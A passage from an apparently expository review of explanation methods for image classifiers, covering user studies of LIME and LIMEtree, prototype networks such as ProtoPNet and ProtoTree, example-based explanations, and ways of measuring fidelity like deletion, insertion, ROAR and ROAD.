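Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. The participants saw a picture divided into three segments, each containing one object, such as a cat, a dog or a ball. Explaining the two most relevant labels for each object took six separate explanations with LIME and a single tree three levels deep with LIMEtree. A short tutorial showed how to read the tree.

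Each participant used both methods in random order, without knowing the methods' names. For each method, they answered six questions about how one object affected the classifier's confidence in another, for example whether the cat made it more confident about the dog, less confident, or neither. They had already answered similar questions by intuition. Those answers overlapped very little with the later ones, so the participants seem to have used the explanations.

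The eight participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME. But all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and found it difficult or very difficult to extract explanations from the tree. Sokol and Flach conclude that people misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident about them. They expect software that extracts answers from the tree to remove the difficulty, but did not test any.

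Eight people answering six questions each gives only 48 answers per method, and answers from the same person are not independent. The paper reports neither the number of correct answers nor a statistical test. Even if seven of the eight had done better with the tree, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The tutorial may have helped too, and most participants knew more about machine learning than an ordinary user.

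The ratings are more convincing than the difference in accuracy, because all eight people agreed. They suggest that an explanation can feel easy without leading to more correct answers. A complete tree for three segments has only eight leaves. If this group found that hard to use, a tree with 32 leaves is unlikely to help most people in its raw form.

### A related test without images

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022) ran a somewhat more detailed test, using tables and text rather than images. In *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, they explained neural networks trained on three medical datasets, a census dataset called Adults and a collection of film reviews, using a variant of LIME with either a linear model or a tree as the surrogate. For 20 cases from each dataset, people familiar with machine learning saw the data and an explanation and guessed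 the label. The linear explanation listed the five highest and five lowest coefficients, and the tree had at most five levels.

| Dataset | Correct with linear explanation | Correct with tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 37% | 62% |
| Hepatitis | 37% | 72% |
| Liver patients | 72% | 52% |
| Adults | 51% | 85% |
| Film reviews | 50% | 72% |

People made better guesses with the tree than with the linear model on four of the five datasets, and they rated the tree clearer on all five. Yet it was slightly less faithful than the linear model in most comparisons. On the film reviews, the tree agreed with the network in 92% of cases and the linear model did so in 93%, a gap far too small to explain the 22-point difference in people's guesses. The form of the explanation probably mattered more, because readers can follow a tree to an answer but have to weigh up a list of ten coefficients themselves.

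The liver data are the exception, because people did worse with the tree there, although they still found it clearer. This may be partly because the tree was less faithful on this dataset, agreeing with the network in at most 82% of cases, compared with 95% for the linear model. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 20 cases per dataset. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh also do not make clear whether they checked the guesses against the network's output or the true label. The network was right about only 71% of liver patients, so someone who predicted its output perfectly could still have scored badly against the true labels.

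## What do explanations by resemblance to known images show?

A decision tree built on the segments of a husky photograph can show that the head matters, but not what about the head led to the label "husky". An explanation by resemblance adds a picture for comparison, such as the head of a husky in the training data. Prototype networks compute their scores from such comparisons, while other methods look for similar pictures afterwards to explain a classifier that doesn't make these comparisons itself.

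### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, and trained it on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a picture in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers called features.
2. The network compares every patch with every prototype. A prototype is a list of features of the same length. Each species has ten, so there are 2,000 in all.
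3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. The logit of each species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

If $z$ is the feature list of a patch and $p_j$ is a prototype, the similarity that the network keeps is

$$g_j = \max_{z} \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ limits the similarity score of a perfect match. With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, for example, the score is 9.2 at a squared distance of 0, 4.6 at 0.01 and 0.7 at 1. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a head prototype of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. If both weights are 1, these two matches add 10.891 to the woodpecker's logit.

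Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The aim is for each training picture to have at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species and none close to a prototype of another. The second stage replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest training patch from the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a real picture. The third adjusts the weights of the final sum and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero.

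Depending on the convolutional layers it used, ProtoPNet ranged from 2.9 percentage points more accurate to 3.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same layers.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype-based networks, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable. Its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third needs evidence.

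### ProtoTree

A reader who wanted to check a ProtoPNet decision completely would have to go through 2,000 similarities. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged the prototypes in a decision tree instead. Each test in their ProtoTree asks whether one prototype is present anywhere in the picture. If $\tilde{z}^*$ is the patch nearest to prototype $p$, the answer is "present" with probability

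$$P(\text{present}) = \exp\bigl(-\lVert \tilde{z}^* - p \rVert\bigr)$$

During training, every picture takes both branches at each test, weighted by these probabilities. A leaf's weight is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the prediction is the weighted average over all leaves. After training, Nauta and colleagues turn the tree into an ordinary one that takes the "present" branch whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 (a distance below about 0.69). On the bird photographs, this version gave the same label as the original tree for 98.7% of pictures.

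The tree's path for a scarlet tanager includes tests for a red chest and a black wing, which are present, and for a black stripe near the eye, which is absent. The absence of a feature can therefore count as evidence, and several species can share a prototype. After pruning, the tree had about 202 prototypes, and an image passed through 8.3 tests on average and at most nine.

ProtoTree's accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. But ProtoTree used a larger network that had already been trained on plant and animal photographs, so the difference does not show that trees are more accurate.

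The displayed patches can also reveal a shortcut the classifier has learned. One test distinguished the gray catbird from the black tern by a green leaf, because the training photographs usually showed terns against sky or water.

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree replace an existing classifier rather than explain it. A ProtoTree trained on the same data as a hospital's current classifier might give a scan the same label but base it on a different part of the scan.

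### Examples for an existing classifier

The simplest way to explain an existing classifier by examples is to show the training images nearest to the new one. Which images are nearest depends on how the method measures distance. Comparing pixels requires no access to the classifier, but two classifiers trained on the same images would then get the same examples, even if they had learned different things. Comparing the features in one of the classifier's inner layers avoids this problem but requires access to that layer.

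Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that judges a house's value by its area alone. The nearest house by ordinary distance may have a similar age but a different area, so it is a poor example of what the classifier considers similar. LEAFAGE looks for better examples using only the classifier's outputs and the training data. It finds the nearest training example with a different predicted label, collects examples of both classes around it, and fits a linear model with weights $w$ that separates them. The dissimilarity between the new case $z$ and a training example $t$ is then

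$$b(t) = \lvert w \cdot t - w \cdot z \rvert \; \lVert t - z \rVert$$

LEAFAGE shows the examples most similar to the new case, from both the predicted class and the other class. Its similarity measure has two factors. The first compares each example with the new case on the features that affect the local model's prediction, and the second keeps the examples close to the new case.

Adhikari and colleagues tested LEAFAGE on tables of numbers. The method needs at least as many training examples per class as there are inputs, and they used ten times as many. A small photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so the same ratio would require about 1.5 million pictures per class. LEAFAGE would need a much shorter description of each image to be practical.

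They also asked 86 people to predict the classifier's output for a house similar to one they had just seen. The average score, apparently out of ten, was 8.83 with examples, 8.40 with no explanation and 7.20 with a chart of feature importance. People scored significantly lower with the chart than with no explanation, but the small advantage of examples over no explanation was not statistically significant.

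ABELE, which Guidotti et al. (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, introduced, was designed for images and generates its examples. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) applies ABELE to photographs of skin and describes the procedure:

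1. The encoder turns the image into a code.
2. ABELE generates many similar codes and asks the classifier for the label of each corresponding image.
3. It fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the codes.
4. It reads off the rule for the original image and the rules that lead to a different label.
5. It generates codes that satisfy each rule and decodes them into images.

The images with the same label are called exemplars, and those with another label are called counter-exemplars. ABELE also derives a heatmap from them. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) reports that the heatmap marks the areas that support the label and those that support a different one.

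Like LIME, ABELE fits a surrogate to the classifier's outputs, but its surrogate is a decision tree that tests numbers in an autoencoder's code instead of visible segments. Those numbers have no obvious meaning, so a reader has to work out the rule by comparing the generated pictures. If the autoencoder can't reproduce a small mark on the skin, those pictures won't show the mark, even if the classifier relies on it.

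Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, generate prototypes without any photographs from the classifier's training data, which might be confidential medical records. Their method does need the classifier's weights and inner features. It starts from the channels of an inner layer, each of which measures how strongly some pattern appears at each position. One visible feature usually affects several channels, so ProDG rotates the feature space to concentrate it in one. It measures success by purity, the value of the strongest position in channel $c$ divided by the length of the whole feature list there:

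$$\text{purity} = \frac{Z_{c,h,w}}{\lVert Z_{:,h,w} \rVert}$$

For example, two channels with values of 3 and 4 have purities of 0.6 and 0.8. A rotation can turn these values into 5 and 0, which gives the first channel a purity of 1. Rotating the final layer's weights in the same way leaves every logit unchanged.

ProDG then adjusts the inputs to FLUX, an image generator, until it produces pictures in which one channel dominates. To explain a new photograph, ProDG displays the generated pictures for the channels that contributed most to the label.

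The rotated network's predictions are unchanged, which guarantees that it is equivalent to the original. Borycki and colleagues say this guarantees faithfulness, but the generated pictures may not show everything that activates a channel. The search for each channel's pictures starts from a class name and is penalised for moving far from it, so the pictures may show a typical object even when the channel also responds to a background. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's own biases affect the result and that specialised fields would need their own generators.

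In the ProDG user study, people saw alternative sets of prototypes for an ImageNet photograph and chose the set that fitted it best. They were right 73% of the time with ProDG, 59% with InfoDisent (another prototype method) and 57% with EPIC (an earlier method that takes its prototypes from real pictures). The questionnaire included only three ImageNet photographs, so these differences may not hold more widely.

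| Method | Pictures shown | Access to the existing classifier | Other material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet and ProtoTree | Patches of training images | None, since they replace it | Labelled training images |
| Nearest images by pixels | Training images | None | Training images |
| Nearest images by inner features | Training images | Inner layer | Training images |
| LEAFAGE | Training examples | Outputs only | Training data |
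| ABELE | Generated images | Outputs only | Images for training an autoencoder |
| EPIC | Patches of real images | Inner layer and weights | A collection of images |
| ProDG | Generated images | Inner layer and weights | An image generator |

Only LEAFAGE and ABELE give model-agnostic explanations of an existing classifier. An auditor who can query a classifier but has no suitable data could use LIME or RISE, but not LEAFAGE or ABELE.

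### Similar to the network, different to a person

ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar when their features are close. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that patches with close features need not look alike. In two experiments, they showed that specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. Compression often makes little visible difference to a photograph, so a person might not see why the matches had changed.

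Such mismatches are possible because training rewards similarity only when it helps to separate the classes. A husky patch has to be closer to a husky prototype than to prototypes of other classes, but it need not look like it. Chen and colleagues reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of albatrosses, but Nauta and colleagues noted that it was not always clear why their network scored a picture as similar to a prototype.

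In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested six prototype networks and ACE, a method that extracts recurring visual concepts without classifying images, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The pictures came from the CUB bird dataset, a collection of car photographs, and seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and related animals. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and in the first two experiments each batch of ten tasks included two with known answers.

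In the first experiment, workers judged whether a highlighted patch was a relevant and identifying part of the animal or car. In the second, they judged whether a prototype and the matching region of a new picture showed the same concept. In both, they saw two candidates from different methods and could accept either, both or neither. In the third, they saw ten prototypes with their matches and said which class they thought the network had chosen.

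| Method | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Network's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | Not tested |

For every method, workers accepted fewer than half of the matches. This supports the objection using ordinary photographs, without crafted noise. Davoodi and colleagues note that the result agrees with HIVE, an earlier study with people that included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Workers accepted only about a third of ProtoTree's matches, even though they accepted nine in ten of its prototypes.

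The high scores in the third experiment don't necessarily contradict this, because the task didn't require workers to see a resemblance. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence value, so workers could choose the class that appeared most often and with the highest confidence. Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten prototypes alone led to the network's original label. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, which makes such counting much harder, and its score was far lower.

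One response to the objection is to explain each match in more detail. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds information to ProtoPNet's prototypes about which visual features, such as colour or shape, mattered most. This could help a reader understand why a blue wing was matched with a blue tail. The added information describes how the network measures similarity but doesn't bring that measure closer to human judgment.

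### Evidence from outside the marked part

A match can also mislead when the two patches look alike, because the features of a patch may contain information from elsewhere in the picture. This is a particular problem in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly mix information among them through attention. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much transformers with part-based explanations depend on this leakage. They processed each explained region without the other patches and recorded the accuracy, first with the existing weights and then after retraining part of the network. They also painted over each region in the average colour and measured how much of its evidence remained:

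$$\text{retained} = \frac{\sum_n \lvert e_n(x_{-n}) \rvert}{\sum_n \lvert e_n(x) \rvert}$$

Here $e_n(x)$ is the evidence the network assigns to region $n$, and $x_{-n}$ is the picture with that region painted over. The figures below are for the bird photographs, and this version of ProtoPNet uses a transformer instead of convolutional layers.

| Network | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained | Evidence retained |
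|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% |

The drop in accuracy before retraining overstates how much the networks depend on leakage, because they had not been trained on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer recovered almost all of its accuracy after retraining. The retained evidence is a better sign of leakage. If a bird's head is removed and the network still assigns the head most of its earlier evidence, much of that evidence must have come from somewhere else.

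Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer to prevent this. It divides the object into six parts, processes each part alone and compares it with a learned prototype of that part for each class. It also compares the 15 possible pairs of parts, and the logit is the exact sum of all these terms. On the bird photographs, its accuracy was 91.9%, against 92.6% for the same network with unrestricted attention. After a part was removed, IsoPartFormer retained only 5.9% of that part's evidence. The contribution it assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, while none of the other networks exceeded 0.34.

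The guarantee applies only once the parts have been chosen, and the network selects them using the whole picture. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over parts and had the network select them again, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Replacing the background with that of another photograph changed the label in 21.5% of cases, largely because it shifted the crop and the outline of the bird. The explanation attributes nothing to the background, so a reader would not learn of this effect from it.

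IsoPartFormer also only partly resolves Hoffmann and colleagues' objection. Isolation ensures that the evidence for a wing comes from the wing, but the network still compares features, and two wings with similar features may look different to a person.

### A pilot study with 33 people

Tomczyk and colleagues compared IsoPartFormer's explanations with those of ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and Grad-CAM. Each of 33 participants completed three trials per method in each of two tasks. In the first task, they saw explanations for four unnamed species and picked the one they thought was for the bird's true species. In the second, they saw a single explanation and judged whether the network's prediction was right. The last column averages their accuracy on correct predictions and on incorrect ones, so always answering "right" would score 50%.

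| Explanation | Picked the true species | Picked the network's choice | Judged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

IsoPartFormer's lead in the first task is weak evidence. It led Grad-CAM by three correct answers, with 99 trials per method, and only its difference from PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The second column resembles forward simulation, except that participants were trying to identify the true species rather than predict the network's output. IsoPartFormer led ProtoViT by five trials in that column, and Tomczyk and colleagues report no significance test for the difference.

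People judged whether the network was right most accurately with Grad-CAM, even though it shows them no prototypes to compare. Participants using IsoPartFormer were barely better than chance, despite its much stronger guarantee about where the evidence comes from.

### How many prototypes settle the label?

Prototype networks usually display only their strongest matches, often ten. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) calculate how many matches a reader would need to see to be certain of the network's label. Their abductive latent explanations are sets of facts about a picture's features that guarantee the network's prediction. In the simplest version, the explanation lists the strongest matches in order, so every unlisted similarity score must lie between the lowest possible score and the last one listed. The list is long enough when the predicted class wins whatever values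 in that range the unlisted scores take.

Suppose a network has two husky prototypes and two wolf prototypes, and each class's logit is the sum of its two prototypes' nonnegative similarities to the image. The strongest match is a husky's ear, with a similarity of 6. A reader who sees only this match knows that the husky logit is at least 6, but the wolf logit could be as high as 12. If the second strongest match is a husky's eye, with a similarity of 4, the husky logit is 10 and the wolf logit can't exceed 8, so the label must be husky. With ten wolf prototypes, the wolf logit could still reach 40, and the explanation would have to list more matches.

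On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, far more than the ten usually shown. A variant that represents prototypes as Gaussian distributions needed 95, ProtoPool 67 and TesNet 58. PIP-Net, which has few non-zero weights in its final layer, needed only 18. The numbers varied greatly between pictures and collections. With the same kind of list, PIP-Net needed 135 on flower photographs. Soria and colleagues also tried explanations that use the distances between prototypes to narrow the possible range. For ProtoPNet on birds, these required more than 1,300 pairs of patches and prototypes on average.

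Davoodi and colleagues found that ProtoPNet usually assigned the same label when they removed all but the ten strongest prototypes. Both results can be true, because removing a prototype sets its contribution to zero, whereas the guarantee has to hold for any value that contribution might have had. Ten prototypes may therefore be enough to reproduce a decision, but a reader who sees only those ten can't rule out that the others would have changed it. ProtoTree avoids this problem when it follows a single path, because the label then depends on at most nine answers about whether a prototype is present. The reader still has to trust the network to detect each prototype correctly.

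## How is fidelity measured, and which methods score best?

Researchers don't know the true reasons behind a trained network's labels, so they test fidelity indirectly, by working out what should happen if an explanation is correct and checking whether it does. For example, if a heatmap marks a husky's head as the most important region, covering the head should lower the network's score for its label more than covering the body or the snow. This is a stricter check than a randomisation test, which shows only whether a heatmap depends on the network's weights. But every fidelity test makes assumptions, and these can change which method scores best.

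### The fit of a surrogate

To compare LIME's surrogate with the classifier, researchers commonly use the weighted $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - \bar{f}\bigr)^2}$$

The symbols come from LIME's formula, with $\pi$ for the weights, and $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average of the classifier's scores. A perfect surrogate gets 1, and one that always predicts $\bar{f}$ gets 0.

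The fidelity score depends on which pictures are used and how they are weighted. For the husky, the linear surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.85 with equal weights and 0.84 with a kernel width of 0.5, but the head's coefficient is almost three times as large with equal weights. With the narrow kernel, the surrogate's large error on the picture of the body alone barely lowers $R^2$, because that picture has about 3,000 times less weight than the complete photograph. A good $R^2$ is therefore not enough to determine how important the head is.

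$R^2$ also can't compare LIME with Grad-CAM or RISE, because their heatmaps don't predict scores.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Every heatmap ranks the regions of an image by importance, and a deletion test uses only this ranking. The experimenter covers the regions one at a time, from most to least important, and runs the classifier after each step. An insertion test starts with the image fully covered and uncovers the regions in the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests.

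Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, define the two areas as

$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 P\bigl(c \mid x_{\setminus \text{top-}f}\bigr)\,df, \qquad \text{Ins} = \int_0^1 P\bigl(c \mid x_{\text{top-}f}\bigr)\,df$$

where $P$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$. In the deletion formula, the most important fraction $f$ of the picture is missing. In the insertion formula, only that fraction is visible. A good explanation makes the probability collapse early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so it has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

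| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, snow | 0.90, 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Body, snow, head | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.43 |

The deletion area for "head, body, snow" is 0.425, the mean of the average scores over its three steps (0.80, 0.40 and 0.075). An explanation that guessed the order would get 0.54 on average, which is the mean area over all six possible orders.

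*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026) both subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.28 for the order that starts with the head and −0.28 for the other. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also measures the smallest change that alters the predicted class. For the husky, this requires covering two segments if the head comes first and all three if it comes last.

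Deletion and insertion scores depend on how a heatmap ranks the parts of an image, not on the size of its numbers. Occlusion, the equally weighted linear fit, Shapley values and RISE all rank the head first, so all four score 0.43 in the deletion test, even though their values for the head range from 0.20 to 0.85.

Faithfulness correlation does use the numbers. The experimenter covers many random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in score with the sum of the heatmap's values $a_i$ over each set $S$:

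$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) argues that covering random single pixels treats them as independent, which is a poor assumption for photographs, so it covers patches instead. It adds that any way of choosing what to cover introduces its own bias.

### Unfamiliar pictures and favourable fills

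A classifier's score may fall during deletion because the evidence for the class is gone, or because the altered picture is unlike any in the training data. Halfway through a deletion curve, half of the photograph is black or grey. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that researchers had recognised by 2017 that these two causes were hard to tell apart.

A fidelity test can also share an explanation method's errors if both fill removed regions the same way. For example, LIME with average-colour patches can miss a classifier's reliance on snow, and a deletion test with the same fill would then repeat the mistake.

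*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that how methods rank in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the fill. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over three fills: black, the mean colour and a blurred copy. This reduces the influence of any one fill, but averaging three biased tests may not remove the bias.

Some methods choose regions using the same quantity that the test measures. The greedy search that Gu and colleagues build on does this for insertion, so it is bound to do well on that test. They modified the search to start from the regions that TRACE had found. For photographs that a ResNet-101 network labelled correctly, this improved the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion area, which should be low, from 0.130 to 0.142. For CLIP RN101, a network trained on captioned images, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046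 to 0.072.

Choosing regions this way is reasonable if the user wants a small set of regions that keeps the score high, but the insertion score is then no longer independent evidence. *Learn to Rank* also trains its method on such an objective, and adds other tests to show that its results are not merely an artefact of it.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with unfamiliar pictures. The procedure is:

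1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the most important pixels, for example the top 10%, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels.

A steep fall in accuracy means that the heatmaps highlighted pixels with information about the label. The new network saw constant patches throughout its training, so the fall can't be due to the patches being unfamiliar.

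This takes a lot of computation. The original paper trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. It used the small CIFAR-10 images because that many training runs on ImageNet were not feasible.

In another test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) didn't reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations did best, which the researchers suspected was because those methods produce smooth heatmaps. Their own method, InputIBA, did about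 as well when they smoothed its heatmaps.

Smoothing a heatmap adds no information about the classifier, so this improvement suggests a problem with the test. When the missing pixels are scattered, a new network can recover most of the picture from their neighbours, which are nearly the same colour, but in a compact hole most of those neighbours are missing too.

A more basic objection is that the heatmaps explain the original network, not the new one. A network trained on huskies without heads could learn to recognise them by body and snow, so its accuracy might hardly fall even if the original network relied on the head. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the pictures, which may not show what the original classifier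 used.

The shape of the holes can also reveal the label. If the heatmaps for huskies always produced a hole in the shape of a husky's head, a new network could learn to recognise the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage. Its alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to tell filled pixels from original ones made far more mistakes with this fill than with a constant colour. Results with and without retraining also agreed closely enough for the paper to drop retraining.

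ROAD therefore takes much less computation than ROAR, and its images look less strange than ones with blacked-out patches. But like blurring, it fills each removed region using the surrounding pixels, so it may leave some of the evidence in place.

### A classifier with a known answer

Researchers could avoid these problems if they knew which pixels a classifier used. Training it on artificial pictures in which only certain objects determine the label isn't enough to establish this, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on pictures where objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Judged by the design of the data, a heatmap that left out the centre would have been marked wrong even though it described the network correctly.

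They therefore set the network's weights by hand. Each picture has patches of several colours on a plain background, and the label is the colour that covers the most pixels. The network's early layers detect each colour, and later layers count its pixels. Each colour's count is its logit, so every pixel of that colour contributes equally. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, comparable in size to a small trained network.

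With the answer known, the test compares the heatmap's values $a_j$ with the true values $g_j$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose only one of three pixels matters, and a heatmap gives that pixel a score of 1 and the other two 0.5 each. The heatmap's precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its $F_1$ is 0.67. Zhang and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.5.

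LIME's result depended on the segmentation algorithm. It failed with Felzenszwalb, an older algorithm that groups similar pixels, and passed with Quickshift. With SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects, it would have passed even at 0.6. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a nearly black grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). Occlusion also failed with the wrong fill. Grad-CAM passed as a way to find evidence for the label, after the researchers smoothed the correct answer to allow for Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

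These results fit the earlier evidence that settings can matter as much as the choice of method. They also come from unusually simple images. Patches of uniform colour are easy to segment, and the background is a perfect fill because the network ignores it, whereas ordinary photographs have no equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues then used the known answer to check the other fidelity tests. They ranked the explanation methods by $F_1$ and compared this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which is related to faithfulness correlation. They did this for two versions of the network. One ignores unknown colours, and the other has extra channels that respond to any unknown colour and disturb the counting, much as a trained network can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar pictures. The table gives each test's rank correlation with the $F_1$ ranking.

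| Network's reaction to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When unknown colours disturbed the network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. The deletion ranking agreed with it more closely, but even without the disturbance that agreement was only 0.61. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on a small number of methods, and a measure other than $F_1$ could have produced a different reference ranking. Still, this is direct evidence that a method can outscore others on an insertion test without being more faithful.

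### Four ways of covering a breast scan

A study of breast scans shows how much the fill matters in practice. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer on magnetic resonance images of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested explanations on 116 scans and hid patches in four ways. The first two were black and white fills, both far outside the range of any real scan. The third, the minimum, was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, uses no fill and instead removes the patch from the network's attention calculations.

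The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better. All the methods listed need access to the network. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over each feature map.

| Method | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
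| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method did much better than a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, every method in the table clearly beat the random order. Testing only with black patches might have suggested that none of the heatmaps was useful. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the result to how strange the covered scans look. The comparison with a random order is essential because HiResCAM's score of 0.358 with black patches would otherwise look better than its 0.417 with attention masking.

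Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods with all four fills, but their order depended on the fill and on how much of the curve was scored. With attention masking, they tied over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% (0.110 against 0.117). Their confidence intervals overlap, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either.

Some attention methods produce the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about, while Grad-CAM's heatmap depends on the class. To compare them on equal terms, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for a heatmap made from the last layer's attention weights alone. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using a separate heatmap for each class.

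Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. However, it works only for transformers and requires access to the network's internals, so an auditor who can see only the outputs has to choose a fill. The classifier was right about only 57% of the scans, and the researchers caution that the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

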